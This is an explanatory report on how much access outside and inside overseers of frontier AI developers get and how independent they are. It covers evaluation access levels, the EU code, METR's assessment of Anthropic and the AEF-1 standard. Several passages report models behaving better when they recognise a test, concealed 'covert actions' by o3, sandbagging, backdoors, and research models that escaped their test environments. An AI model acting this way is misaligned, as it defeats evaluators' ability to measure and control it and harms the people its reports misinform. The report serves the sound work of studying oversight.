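# Access and independence in the oversight of AI developers

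## Who oversees AI developers, and why access and independence seem to conflict

Overseers of AI developers check whether the companies that build advanced AI systems do so safely. Some are employees of those companies, while others work for outside testing organisations, consultancies, universities, newspapers or governments. They all need access and independence, but it is hard to have both at once. Access is what an overseer can see, run, ask and keep. Independence is freedom from ties or threats that could change what the overseer examines, concludes or publishes.

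The companies at issue are frontier AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier developer trains such a model from scratch or substantially extends the capabilities of one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind qualify, but a bank that uses one of their models for customer service does not. A system no longer meets the definition once the best systems are more than a year ahead of it. Legislators often prefer a fixed threshold. New York's is $500 million in annual revenue, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a survey by disclose.io, which campaigns for the legal protection of security researchers.

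Frontier developers publish a good deal about safety, much of it in "system cards", the reports that accompany a new model and describe its abilities and risks. But readers usually cannot tell exactly what conditions a test ran under, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests either, because companies do not release evaluations in reproducible form, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Full publication would not be a good remedy, because a detailed account of how a safeguard works also helps people defeat it. So somebody has to look at confidential material on everyone else's behalf.

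AI developers already test the safety of their own models, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on that alone. First, developers have a limited understanding of how their systems might cause harm, and close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts. Second, the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from the release, so its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. To show that outsiders help, Brundage and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. This is real but modest evidence, because the developers' own teams might have caught the same problems a little later. Several of the authors also work for organisations that evaluate or audit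 AI systems and would gain from more demand for that service.

### Evaluation, audit and inspection

People use these three words loosely, but they name different activities that call for different kinds of access.

An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, an evaluator might set a model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it solves. No one has to agree beforehand on what a good score would be. Verification is narrower and checks whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used in training.

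*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison between how a product behaves and clearly stated expectations, standards or claims. The auditor gives a conclusion that people who never see the evidence can rely on. An auditor may run evaluations, but will also want records, internal documents and interviews. Audits of frontier developers in this sense barely exist. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found none that met their full definition. The closest were a handful of early cases at their lowest level of assurance, such as one in which METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

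Inspections differ from audits in where their authority comes from. A public official has the legal power to enter a company's premises and examine its records without an invitation, as happens in nursing homes in the United States. Raji and colleagues found that because agencies have few staff, they tend to inspect in response to a complaint or an estimate of risk and seldom cover every firm. An inspection can end in an order or a fine, whereas an audit ends in an opinion that somebody else has to act on.

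### First, second and third parties

People also classify oversight by the overseer's relationship to the company, usually with labels from older industries. Raji and colleagues define a first-party audit as a company's check of its own products, such as an in-house ethics team's tests of a model before launch. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract does the checking. For example, a city that is buying facial recognition software tests it for bias or hires someone to do so. In a third-party audit, an independent body comes in specifically to conduct the audit. Their example is from 2018, when Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess how its entry into Myanmar had affected human rights.

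Facebook chose the assessor in that example, and sources differ on whether a body hired by the audited company counts as a third party. Raji and colleagues say that usage varies, and that some people would not call such a body's oversight "external" because of who pays it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a hired firm as a second party, and only an organisation with no contractual relationship to the developer as a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired firm an "external" auditor, and uses "third party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company did not hire.

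None of these definitions of "third party" is wrong, but people who use different ones can end up arguing about the term instead of the facts. The broad definition, which covers anyone outside the developer who is not its customer, is safer. It leaves open who pays the third party, which has to be checked separately, so the label alone does not show whether a firm is independent.

### The insider

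The developer's own staff are at one end of the range. The internal safety team runs the tests and helps to design the safeguards. A separate internal audit function checks whether the safeguards, and the decisions about them, work as the company believes. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe the standard arrangement, which dates from the 1930s and is now routine in listed companies and banks. A chief audit executive draws up a plan, the board approves it, and the auditors report directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine.

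Professional standards entitle internal auditors to unrestricted access to the data, records, systems, property and staff they need. They can sit with a team for months and see whether people follow a written procedure or work around it. Gomez and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show why this matters. Boeing had documented its procedures, and only audits of day-to-day operations revealed that people were systematically not following them.

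A company may not want even its own auditors to have access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that encode everything the model has learned, because they are valuable enough to steal and dangerous in the wrong hands. But internal auditors at least work within the company's security perimeter, so nothing sensitive has to leave it.

The weakness of internal audit is that the auditor works for the company being audited. Reporting to the board protects an auditor from a hostile product manager but not from the board itself, and it does little for the public, which may never see the findings. Gomez and colleagues concede that outsiders can regard purely internal work as "marking one's own homework". Raji and colleagues cite the treatment of researchers at Google and Facebook. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language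 models, a technology that later proved central to the company's plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation campaigns. These cases show that an employer can dismiss or silence employees whose findings are unwelcome, but not that internal audit would have failed in the same way, because the researchers lacked an audit function's line to the board.

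A company can also buy internal audit from an outside firm, or keep a small core team and bring in specialists. Gomez and colleagues' comparison of these options illustrates the conflict between access and independence. In-house staff have the best access but the least credibility with outsiders. A fully outsourced team looks the most independent, but it lacks deep knowledge of the company and can work only if the company shares sensitive information with outsiders. Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed arrangement, and they note that companies do move between arrangements. For example, the British bank Monzo began with fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

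Most of this is still only a proposal for frontier developers. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage systemic risk adequately, but they can choose who. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone inside or outside frontier developers was yet checking how they govern themselves as whole organisations.

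### The outsider

An academic or journalist with an ordinary account is at the other end. They owe the developer nothing and can publish anything, but like any customer, they see only the model's answers to their prompts.

Outside researchers can learn a lot by testing released products. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of flaws that independent researchers found this way, including safeguards that failed in less widely spoken languages and ways to remove a model's safeguards, undetected, through the fine-tuning service that the developer offers customers. But much remains hidden from outsiders. When a product refuses a request, they cannot tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the request, or the user interface cut the answer off. The developer may also change the model between one week's tests and the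 next.

Outside researchers' freedom was also less secure than it looked. Anyone can read a search engine's results, but using the leading AI models required an account and agreement to terms of service. Longpre and colleagues reported that in early 2024 the leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws. The terms were meant to deter misuse, but they made no exception for honest research, and companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or appeal. Longpre and colleagues also feared lawsuits.

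Some researchers reportedly delayed their work or showed results only to close contacts. Others chose less sensitive subjects, for example by testing text when images would have revealed more. This account comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, all of whom had an interest in the outcome, so it shows that the problem existed but not how common it was. Some companies offered special programmes for researchers, but the companies chose the participants, and the strong impression was that knowing someone on the staff helped.

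The paper asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, either by letting a trusted university or non-profit decide which researchers qualify or by giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter making the same request in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

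Later steps were piecemeal. The US Copyright Office granted AI research no exemption from the federal ban on breaking digital locks, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* cites, as some reassurance, the view that common testing techniques may not violate the ban. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a standard form of protection, which SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes as a shared framework for authorising tests. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop reported that companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does.

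Legislators have not filled the gap. By late August 2026, California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had enacted laws on frontier AI. Several of the state measures in the disclose.io survey protect "good faith" statements by developers or whistleblowing by employees, but none of those clauses covers independent testing. US Department of Justice policy tells prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, but it expressly gives researchers no right they could enforce in court. Outsiders can still say anything about a frontier model, but the developer largely decides whether they keep their accounts.

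### The claim

More access usually seems to come with less independence, so any system of oversight would have to choose between them. Brundage and colleagues describe the same tension but think better institutions can overcome it. They write that a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outside assessors may be free of conflicts of interest but often cannot see enough to judge the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, similarly associates insiders with deep knowledge of the systems and outsiders with independent methods.

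The word "usually" makes this claim partly empirical. It means that existing overseers with more access tend to be less independent. The field fit this pattern at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A select few got more, typically under confidential contracts, but depended on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. However, the practice is young and voluntary, and parts of this description are already out of date. Apollo Research, an evaluator that now wants to place its own staff inside developers, states in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers often used to get only the finished model, shortly before its release. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work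 with third-party evaluators, amid questions about how independent the field is. California and dozens of countries want to make audits compulsory, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Why access and independence seem to conflict is also an empirical question. Access itself may weaken independence, because people who spend months alongside a company's staff come to see things as the staff do. Or the cause may be the developer's control over access, since a company that decides whom to admit can favour agreeable overseers and drop the others. If the second explanation is right, an overseer whom the developer could not turn away might have full access without losing any independence.

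Other parts of the claim depend on how its terms are defined. If an independent overseer is by definition one with no contract with the developer, then every evaluator who signs an agreement to get access loses independence, and no evidence about how such evaluators behave could count against the claim. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) instead treats the auditor's relation to the developer and the auditor's access as two separate dimensions, and counts an outside certifier with authority to see internal information as an ordinary case. If independence is a matter of degree, "less independence" might also mean either a fatal compromise or a small, tolerable one.

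Even if access and independence usually conflict, an overseer has to choose between them only if no arrangement can provide both. A single working counterexample would show that some arrangement can, though the general pattern could still hold. Other industries are the obvious place to look for one. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, and all of them had some way of giving auditors access to confidential information. That finding alone doesn't establish whether the auditors stayed independent once they had access.

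## What counts as meaningful access

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let an outside non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC's evaluation team later became METR. In the model's system card, OpenAI reported that ARC had early access to several versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further on its own examples). ARC also never had the version OpenAI released. It found the versions it tested ineffective at the task.

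That finding was weaker than it sounds because ARC had tested earlier versions of the model. The released version could work with longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem-solving, and OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities, but it launched the model without waiting for either.

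Both gaps in access made ARC's evaluation more likely to miss a dangerous capability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes two errors that better access can reduce: false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability, and false positives, where the evaluator overestimates what the model can do. A false positive might occur because the evaluator had no time to repeat a strange result or no background information to explain it. Developers have their own reason to worry about false positives, which can delay a harmless model.

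In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general case in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, a model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so black-box results depend heavily on the tester's skill at writing prompts. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch its behaviour. For example, if a model works with 50,000 different word fragments and a backdoor's trigger is a sequence of five, the tester has about 3 × 10²³ candidates to search.

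The argument is weaker for ordinary dangerous abilities. A model that can write working malware will probably do so for a competent tester once it no longer refuses. Most of the evidence that deeper access reveals more problems comes from models whose weights anyone can download. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026. Casper is an author of both papers, so the second does not independently support the first.

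### Access to the model

An evaluator with an ordinary account can start testing only after release, when any harm may already have begun. The product's filters also interfere with testing, and usage limits may allow too few tests for a statistically meaningful result. Access before release solves the timing problem, but avoiding the filters and limits requires a different kind of model or different permissions.

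Evaluators also benefit from access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a model fails a hacking exercise, an evaluator cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model was unable to do it, declined to, or deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The chain of thought often shows which of these happened, but only if it includes what actually drives the model's behaviour.

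Meaningful access can also include a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Without it, a test of dangerous knowledge partly measures how often the model refuses. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, the evaluator still doesn't know what someone could extract by getting past the refusals. Permission to switch off the separate filters on inputs and outputs helps for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues count all of this as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only text. The term usually covers only inputs and outputs, so two people who both say "black-box" may mean quite different arrangements.

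Some abilities do not show up under any prompt the evaluator tries but appear after a little extra training, so fine-tuning gives a more reliable estimate of the most a model can do than prompting alone. Access to fine-tuning matters most when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model, because an evaluator without it is testing something weaker than what the public will get.

Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning in an intermediate "grey-box" category, along with access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word fragment. These probabilities make rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering "yes" to some question, an evaluator who can read the probabilities sees that figure at once, while one who can only collect answers needs about 3,000 of them to be 95% sure of seeing at least one "yes". The advantage shrinks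 when the behaviour is a long course of action, because a model can reach the same outcome by many routes, each involving thousands of word fragments.

White-box access lets evaluators read a model's activations, the internal values it produces while working on an input. They can train simple detectors, called probes, to recognise patterns in these values, such as those that accompany lying. They can also change the values directly and observe the effect, or use gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output, to construct attacks that no person would think of. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods revealed dangerous abilities that testing with prompts had missed. Developers guard this access most closely because it also makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model or steal its secrets.

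### Information and people

An evaluator cannot learn much about a company from its model alone, and also needs documents and records. Charnock and colleagues sort the useful information into four groups: training data, deployment plans, internal evaluations, and safeguards.

Knowing what is in the training data helps an evaluator guess which dangerous subjects a model may have learned and where to look for them. It can also help the evaluator check whether the test questions were in the data. If they were, the model may have memorised the answers, and a high score does not show that it can solve new problems of that kind. Deployment details matter because the software around a model, such as its tools and the program that feeds it instructions, can greatly change its performance. An evaluator who tests only the bare model may underestimate what the deployed product can do.

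Access to a company's internal evaluations lets outside evaluators compare the results with their own. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, which is better than nothing but leaves METR to take OpenAI's word for it. With the full reports and transcripts, an evaluator could see whether the company had tried hard to bring out a dangerous ability, and whether it had tested the model only with its safeguards on. There is a more encouraging precedent for access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, details of how the filters worked, and a list of known weaknesses, so that the testers could attack the filters more precisely.

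These four groups are suited to testing a model but are much less useful for assessing the developer's conduct. For that, an overseer would want logs of how staff and automated agents use models inside the company, and records of what has gone wrong. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting the incidents but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. If the companies had stayed silent, even perfect white-box access to a finished model would not have revealed what an earlier version had done months before.

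Apollo Research makes a similar point about timing. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst scenarios would occur in that period, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. Evaluators cannot assess these risks by testing the final version shortly before release. Apollo wants to do this work itself, but its argument does not depend on who does it.

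Overseers also need to talk to staff to learn whether a company follows its procedures. The proposal by Charnock and colleagues has no category for access to staff, beyond a suggestion that companies appoint a liaison to coordinate the evaluation. A liaison saves time but can become the only person the evaluator meets. Engineers know which alarms everybody ignores and which test somebody dropped to meet a deadline, and they may never have written this down. An overseer who can choose whom to interview has some chance of finding a gap between procedure and practice like the one at Boeing. Reading the company's policies only lets an overseer check that they are sensible.

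### Time and computing power

Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough time to run existing tests and try familiar attacks. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, build the software that lets a model attempt long tasks, or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. All of these limits can produce false negatives. For example, if nobody has time to investigate a failed run, evaluators may wrongly conclude that the model cannot do the task.

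A longer evaluation period delays the release, and the developer may keep improving the model in the meantime, so the version the evaluator studied may not be the one released. This was part of the problem in evaluating GPT-4. An evaluator therefore needs a stable version to study, and then enough time with the final version to check that the findings still hold.

Limited computing power also restricts what evaluators can learn. Many current models do better on hard tasks when they can work for longer, so an evaluator who can run them only briefly will underestimate them. Evaluators who see only a model's text output can measure rare behaviour only by running the model many times.

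Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access seldom makes up for the lack of another. Even with full knowledge of the training data, an evaluator who cannot look inside the model will not easily find a backdoor. An evaluator with only a week will not get through a thousand pages of internal reports. Some kinds of access do partly make up for others. For example, an evaluator who is short of time needs fewer runs if they can see the probabilities behind a model's answers, because these carry more information than the answers alone.

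### Three proposed levels

To make arrangements easier to compare, the paper defines three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only version, filters on or off | Subjects included in and excluded from training, system prompt, statements about internal results, description and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
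| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, output probabilities, filter responses | Adds connections to tools and data, settings used in operation, detailed methods of internal evaluations | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to filters | Adds detailed contents of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

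The lowest level is more demanding than its description as "black-box model access and minimal information" suggests. It includes information about the safeguards' architecture and measured performance, and it gives evaluators 20 business days, about four times as long as the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got. Charnock and colleagues had found no frontier company that gave anyone more than 20.

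The paper describes AL2 as clearly within companies' reach and cites companies that had already provided various parts of it. But the examples come from different companies and different years. They show that each part is feasible, but not that a company has ever given one evaluator all of them. The paper also cautions that it relies on public information, so companies may have given more access privately.

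The levels describe access for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and an overseer with AL3 could still know nothing about last month's incidents. In September 2026, frontier companies including Anthropic and OpenAI committed to a different kind of access, similar to an employee's, covering their training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence.

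### What the EU code asks for

Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to interpret the EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the relevant commitments. Signatories promise evaluation teams "adequate access" to the model. "As appropriate", this includes its activations, gradients, raw outputs and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise information such as relevant training data and past results, adequate computing budgets, and engineering support to fix bugs or refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is. Independent external evaluators are entitled to adequate access and resources on the same terms, subject to security checks. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable evaluation period for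 most risks and methods.

The code defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it follows best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to these three standards in order. This is their own reading, and they stress that following best practice will not always be enough to comply.

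The lowest standard is somewhat circular, because the code defines best practice as what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If all of them gave evaluators a week and a chat window, they could try to call that best practice. Two things make this harder. According to the preamble, appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, which the code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. A fixed example such as 20 business days is also harder to weaken through interpretation than an adjective.

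The code still doesn't specify which kinds of access are needed to test for which risks, so a company and an evaluator can cite the same sentence and disagree about whether a test for deception requires activations. Its list of information for evaluation teams, which is not meant to be exhaustive, omits incident records, logs of internal use and interviews with staff. A company can also go without external evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if the company searches early but fails to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

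### What 300 clean runs would prove

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 tasks, each with an opportunity to deceive the user, and finds no misconduct. If the true rate of misconduct were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 0.01. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit.

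An upper bound of 1% still allows as many as 10,000 incidents in a million uses. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs without an incident. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the test runs are a fair sample of the model's behaviour in real use. That assumption fails if the model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that several recent models have speculated in their chains of thought that they were being tested. Suppose the model in the example recognises 90% of the tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other 30 runs show what it does when it detects no test, and if all 30 are clean, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in that situation is about 10%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. A model that deceived every real user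 would then produce the same 300 clean runs as one that deceived nobody, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Apollo and OpenAI jointly measured the size of this effect by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and recording how often it took covert actions, roughly meaning misbehaviour that it concealed. Removing its reasoning about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An error on the scale of the first result would turn a bound of 1% into one of about 2%, which is unwelcome but manageable. However, o3 misbehaved often in every condition, so the result gives little idea of how far off the bound would be for a model that misbehaved only when it detected no test.

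Several kinds of further access would help with the 300 runs. The easiest to provide is the chain of thought, which lets the evaluator set aside runs where the model mentions a test, though models do not always mention it. When Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that puts activations into words, it found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model expressed. If those rates held in the example, reading the chain of thought would flag two or three runs, while these white-box methods would flag about 20.

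Excluding 20 of the 300 runs barely changes the bound, which is about 1.1% for the remaining 280. Another Anthropic method found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time, and excluding that share would raise the bound only to about 1.2%. These figures don't support Apollo's advice to assume that awareness is always present and always affects black-box results, except as a precaution. The case for the precaution is that nobody knows how much the current tools miss, and that awareness may be concentrated in the runs that matter, which are those that tempt the model most.

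A more direct check is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and repeat the tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by inhibiting the internal patterns associated with being tested, and certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. An outside evaluator with the same tool could run the 300 tasks again. If it still found no misconduct, the 1% bound would be much more believable, provided that the suppression worked and did not disturb the model in other ways. Apollo asks developers who have such tools to give outside evaluators equivalent ones.

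Logs offer another way around the problem, because they record what the model did when there was no test to recognise. An evaluator could search a sample of the model's real work inside the company for the same misconduct. Spotting deception in messy records is harder than scoring a prepared task, but the sample comes from the behaviour that people want to know about.

### How much is enough

Developers accept that some evaluators need more than an ordinary user account, but dispute that all of them need full access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) bases access on the purpose of the assessment. An assessor repeating a company's own test needs a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. An assessor using new methods needs more hands-on time with the model, but may need only a representative version and existing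 documents. A reviewer checking whether the evidence supports a company's safety argument mostly needs documents. The forum says that in each case assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and that companies should protect training data and model weights.

Limiting access to what is necessary is reasonable to a degree, because weights are no use to someone checking a chain of reasoning, and every extra person with sensitive access is a security risk. But if the developer decides what is necessary, it can set the limits of an investigation into itself, perhaps in good faith. The principle also works badly for open-ended searches, because nobody can list in advance the records that would reveal an unexpected problem. The forum itself recognises that documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they do work.

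Apollo Research proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer. If a company's own evaluators relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative is just as good. The rule's merit is that it uses the company's own behaviour as evidence of what access evaluators need. Its weakness is that a company with shallow internal testing would have to give outsiders very little access.

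A different objection is that even generous access may produce nothing useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title and raises the question of how to ensure useful results now that leading companies have promised evaluators access. The worry is well founded because evaluation methods are immature. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report from a workshop that many existing evaluation practices are poorly suited to systems that act on their own over long periods and pursue open-ended goals.

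A result is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. The 300 clean runs fail that standard if the model recognises every test, and tests can also fail it for more ordinary reasons. The Frontier Model Forum says that a biological weapons assessment may only measure general knowledge of microbiology, and that hacking contests may reward skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network. Access to the weights would not fix either problem.

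Evaluators should therefore publish, next to each conclusion, what they could not examine and which experiments might have changed their minds. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 named two experiments that ARC had not yet run, so readers in 2023 could tell how little the reassuring result had settled. None of this justifies giving evaluators less access, because without access to a company's methods, outsiders could not discover that a biology test measured the wrong thing.

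## What independence consists of

Access determines what an overseer can find, while whether it looks and reports what it finds depends on independence. An evaluator can be independent of a developer in one respect and tied to it in another. For example, an evaluator barred from taking a developer's money may still have friends who work there. But people often treat independence as a single quality that outsiders have and insiders lack. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI accountability through better third party evaluations*, for instance, describes third-party evaluations as independent from company interests.

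### The parts, and how they come apart

An evaluator can have some of these parts of independence without others, as METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 illustrates. For eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed employees and studied internal data to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's published account, reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic. By the usual measure, that made METR financially independent, but it did accept free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter and sell the use of their models.

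Organisational independence depends on who can give the overseer orders. A developer's internal audit team lacks it, whatever its budget. A charity that takes no money from developers would also lack it if their executives controlled its board. A commercial tester can have it even if developers pay for its work.

Personal independence depends on the jobs, shares, relatives and friends of the people who do the work. An organisation whose funding is independent of the developer can still assign someone with personal ties to it. In the Anthropic project, one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job.

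Methodological independence means that the overseer chooses what to ask and how to answer it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was free to tell the public about the change but could not answer the question. A tester can also bring new methods to a question the company chose, which may be all the Frontier Model Forum means when it says that outsiders bring independent methods.

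Developers can also influence an evaluator's methods in less direct ways. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the companies that create AI play a key role in designing and marketing the evaluations that policymakers want to use to govern it. An evaluator who adopts a popular benchmark may be adopting a developer's view of what matters. Developers can also gain influence by observing the evaluation. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), it is hard to trust an evaluation's independence or its results if the evaluator has no privacy from the developer. A developer that can read test questions as they arrive could prepare its rebuttal early or train its next model to pass.

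Editorial independence is an assessor's control over its report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR therefore had much more control over its conclusions than over the evidence it could present for them.

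An evaluator may also depend on a developer's goodwill for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Refusing Anthropic's money did not remove this risk.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. An overseer is independent in fact if its ties do not affect its work. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about its ties would not expect them to affect its work. Outsiders can rarely observe independence in fact, and even the overseer may misjudge its own motives, so conflict-of-interest rules mostly regulate appearances.

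*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test of this kind from METR's conflict policy. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable person unaffiliated with METR, after reading this, would "have materially less trust in the assessment". The test is a good one because the hypothetical reader is fully informed, so an evaluator cannot pass it by concealing a tie. Its weakness is that METR's own staff judge how that reader would react, and people in a small field may underestimate how much friendships within it would reduce an outsider's trust.

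Bak-Coleman is right that perception matters in its own right, but he goes too far in concluding that independence is ultimately a matter of what a reasonable external observer would perceive. A tie can bias a report even if nobody finds it suspicious, and a tie that looks terrible may have no effect.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has a serious safety problem, and that an evaluator detects such problems 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator reports everything it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to about 17%. If it withholds half of its findings, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 38%. Now suppose the evaluator reports everything, but readers think there is a one-in-four chance that it withholds half. For those readers, a clean report lowers the chance to 23%. The honest evaluator's report reassures them less than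 it would if they fully trusted it, and the evaluator can fix this only by giving them better grounds for trust.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation and research organisations, has tried to turn such grounds into a written standard. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the forum.

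Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the system provider, the company whose model is under evaluation, has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 permits lesser ties, such as a competitor's equity in the evaluator, but requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The evaluator completes a checklist, which includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

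AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies, sets a somewhat stricter standard. Developers should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. The letter recommends AEF-1 as an example of terms worth codifying and cites early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which is also now evaluating Anthropic.

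Bak-Coleman's first essay, in November 2026, argued that the forum's members were too closely connected to the AI industry to count as independent. The only reply he reports came from people involved in the project, who pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. A few days later, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identified five loopholes in the standard, which concern employment, competitors, personal relationships, future access and donors.

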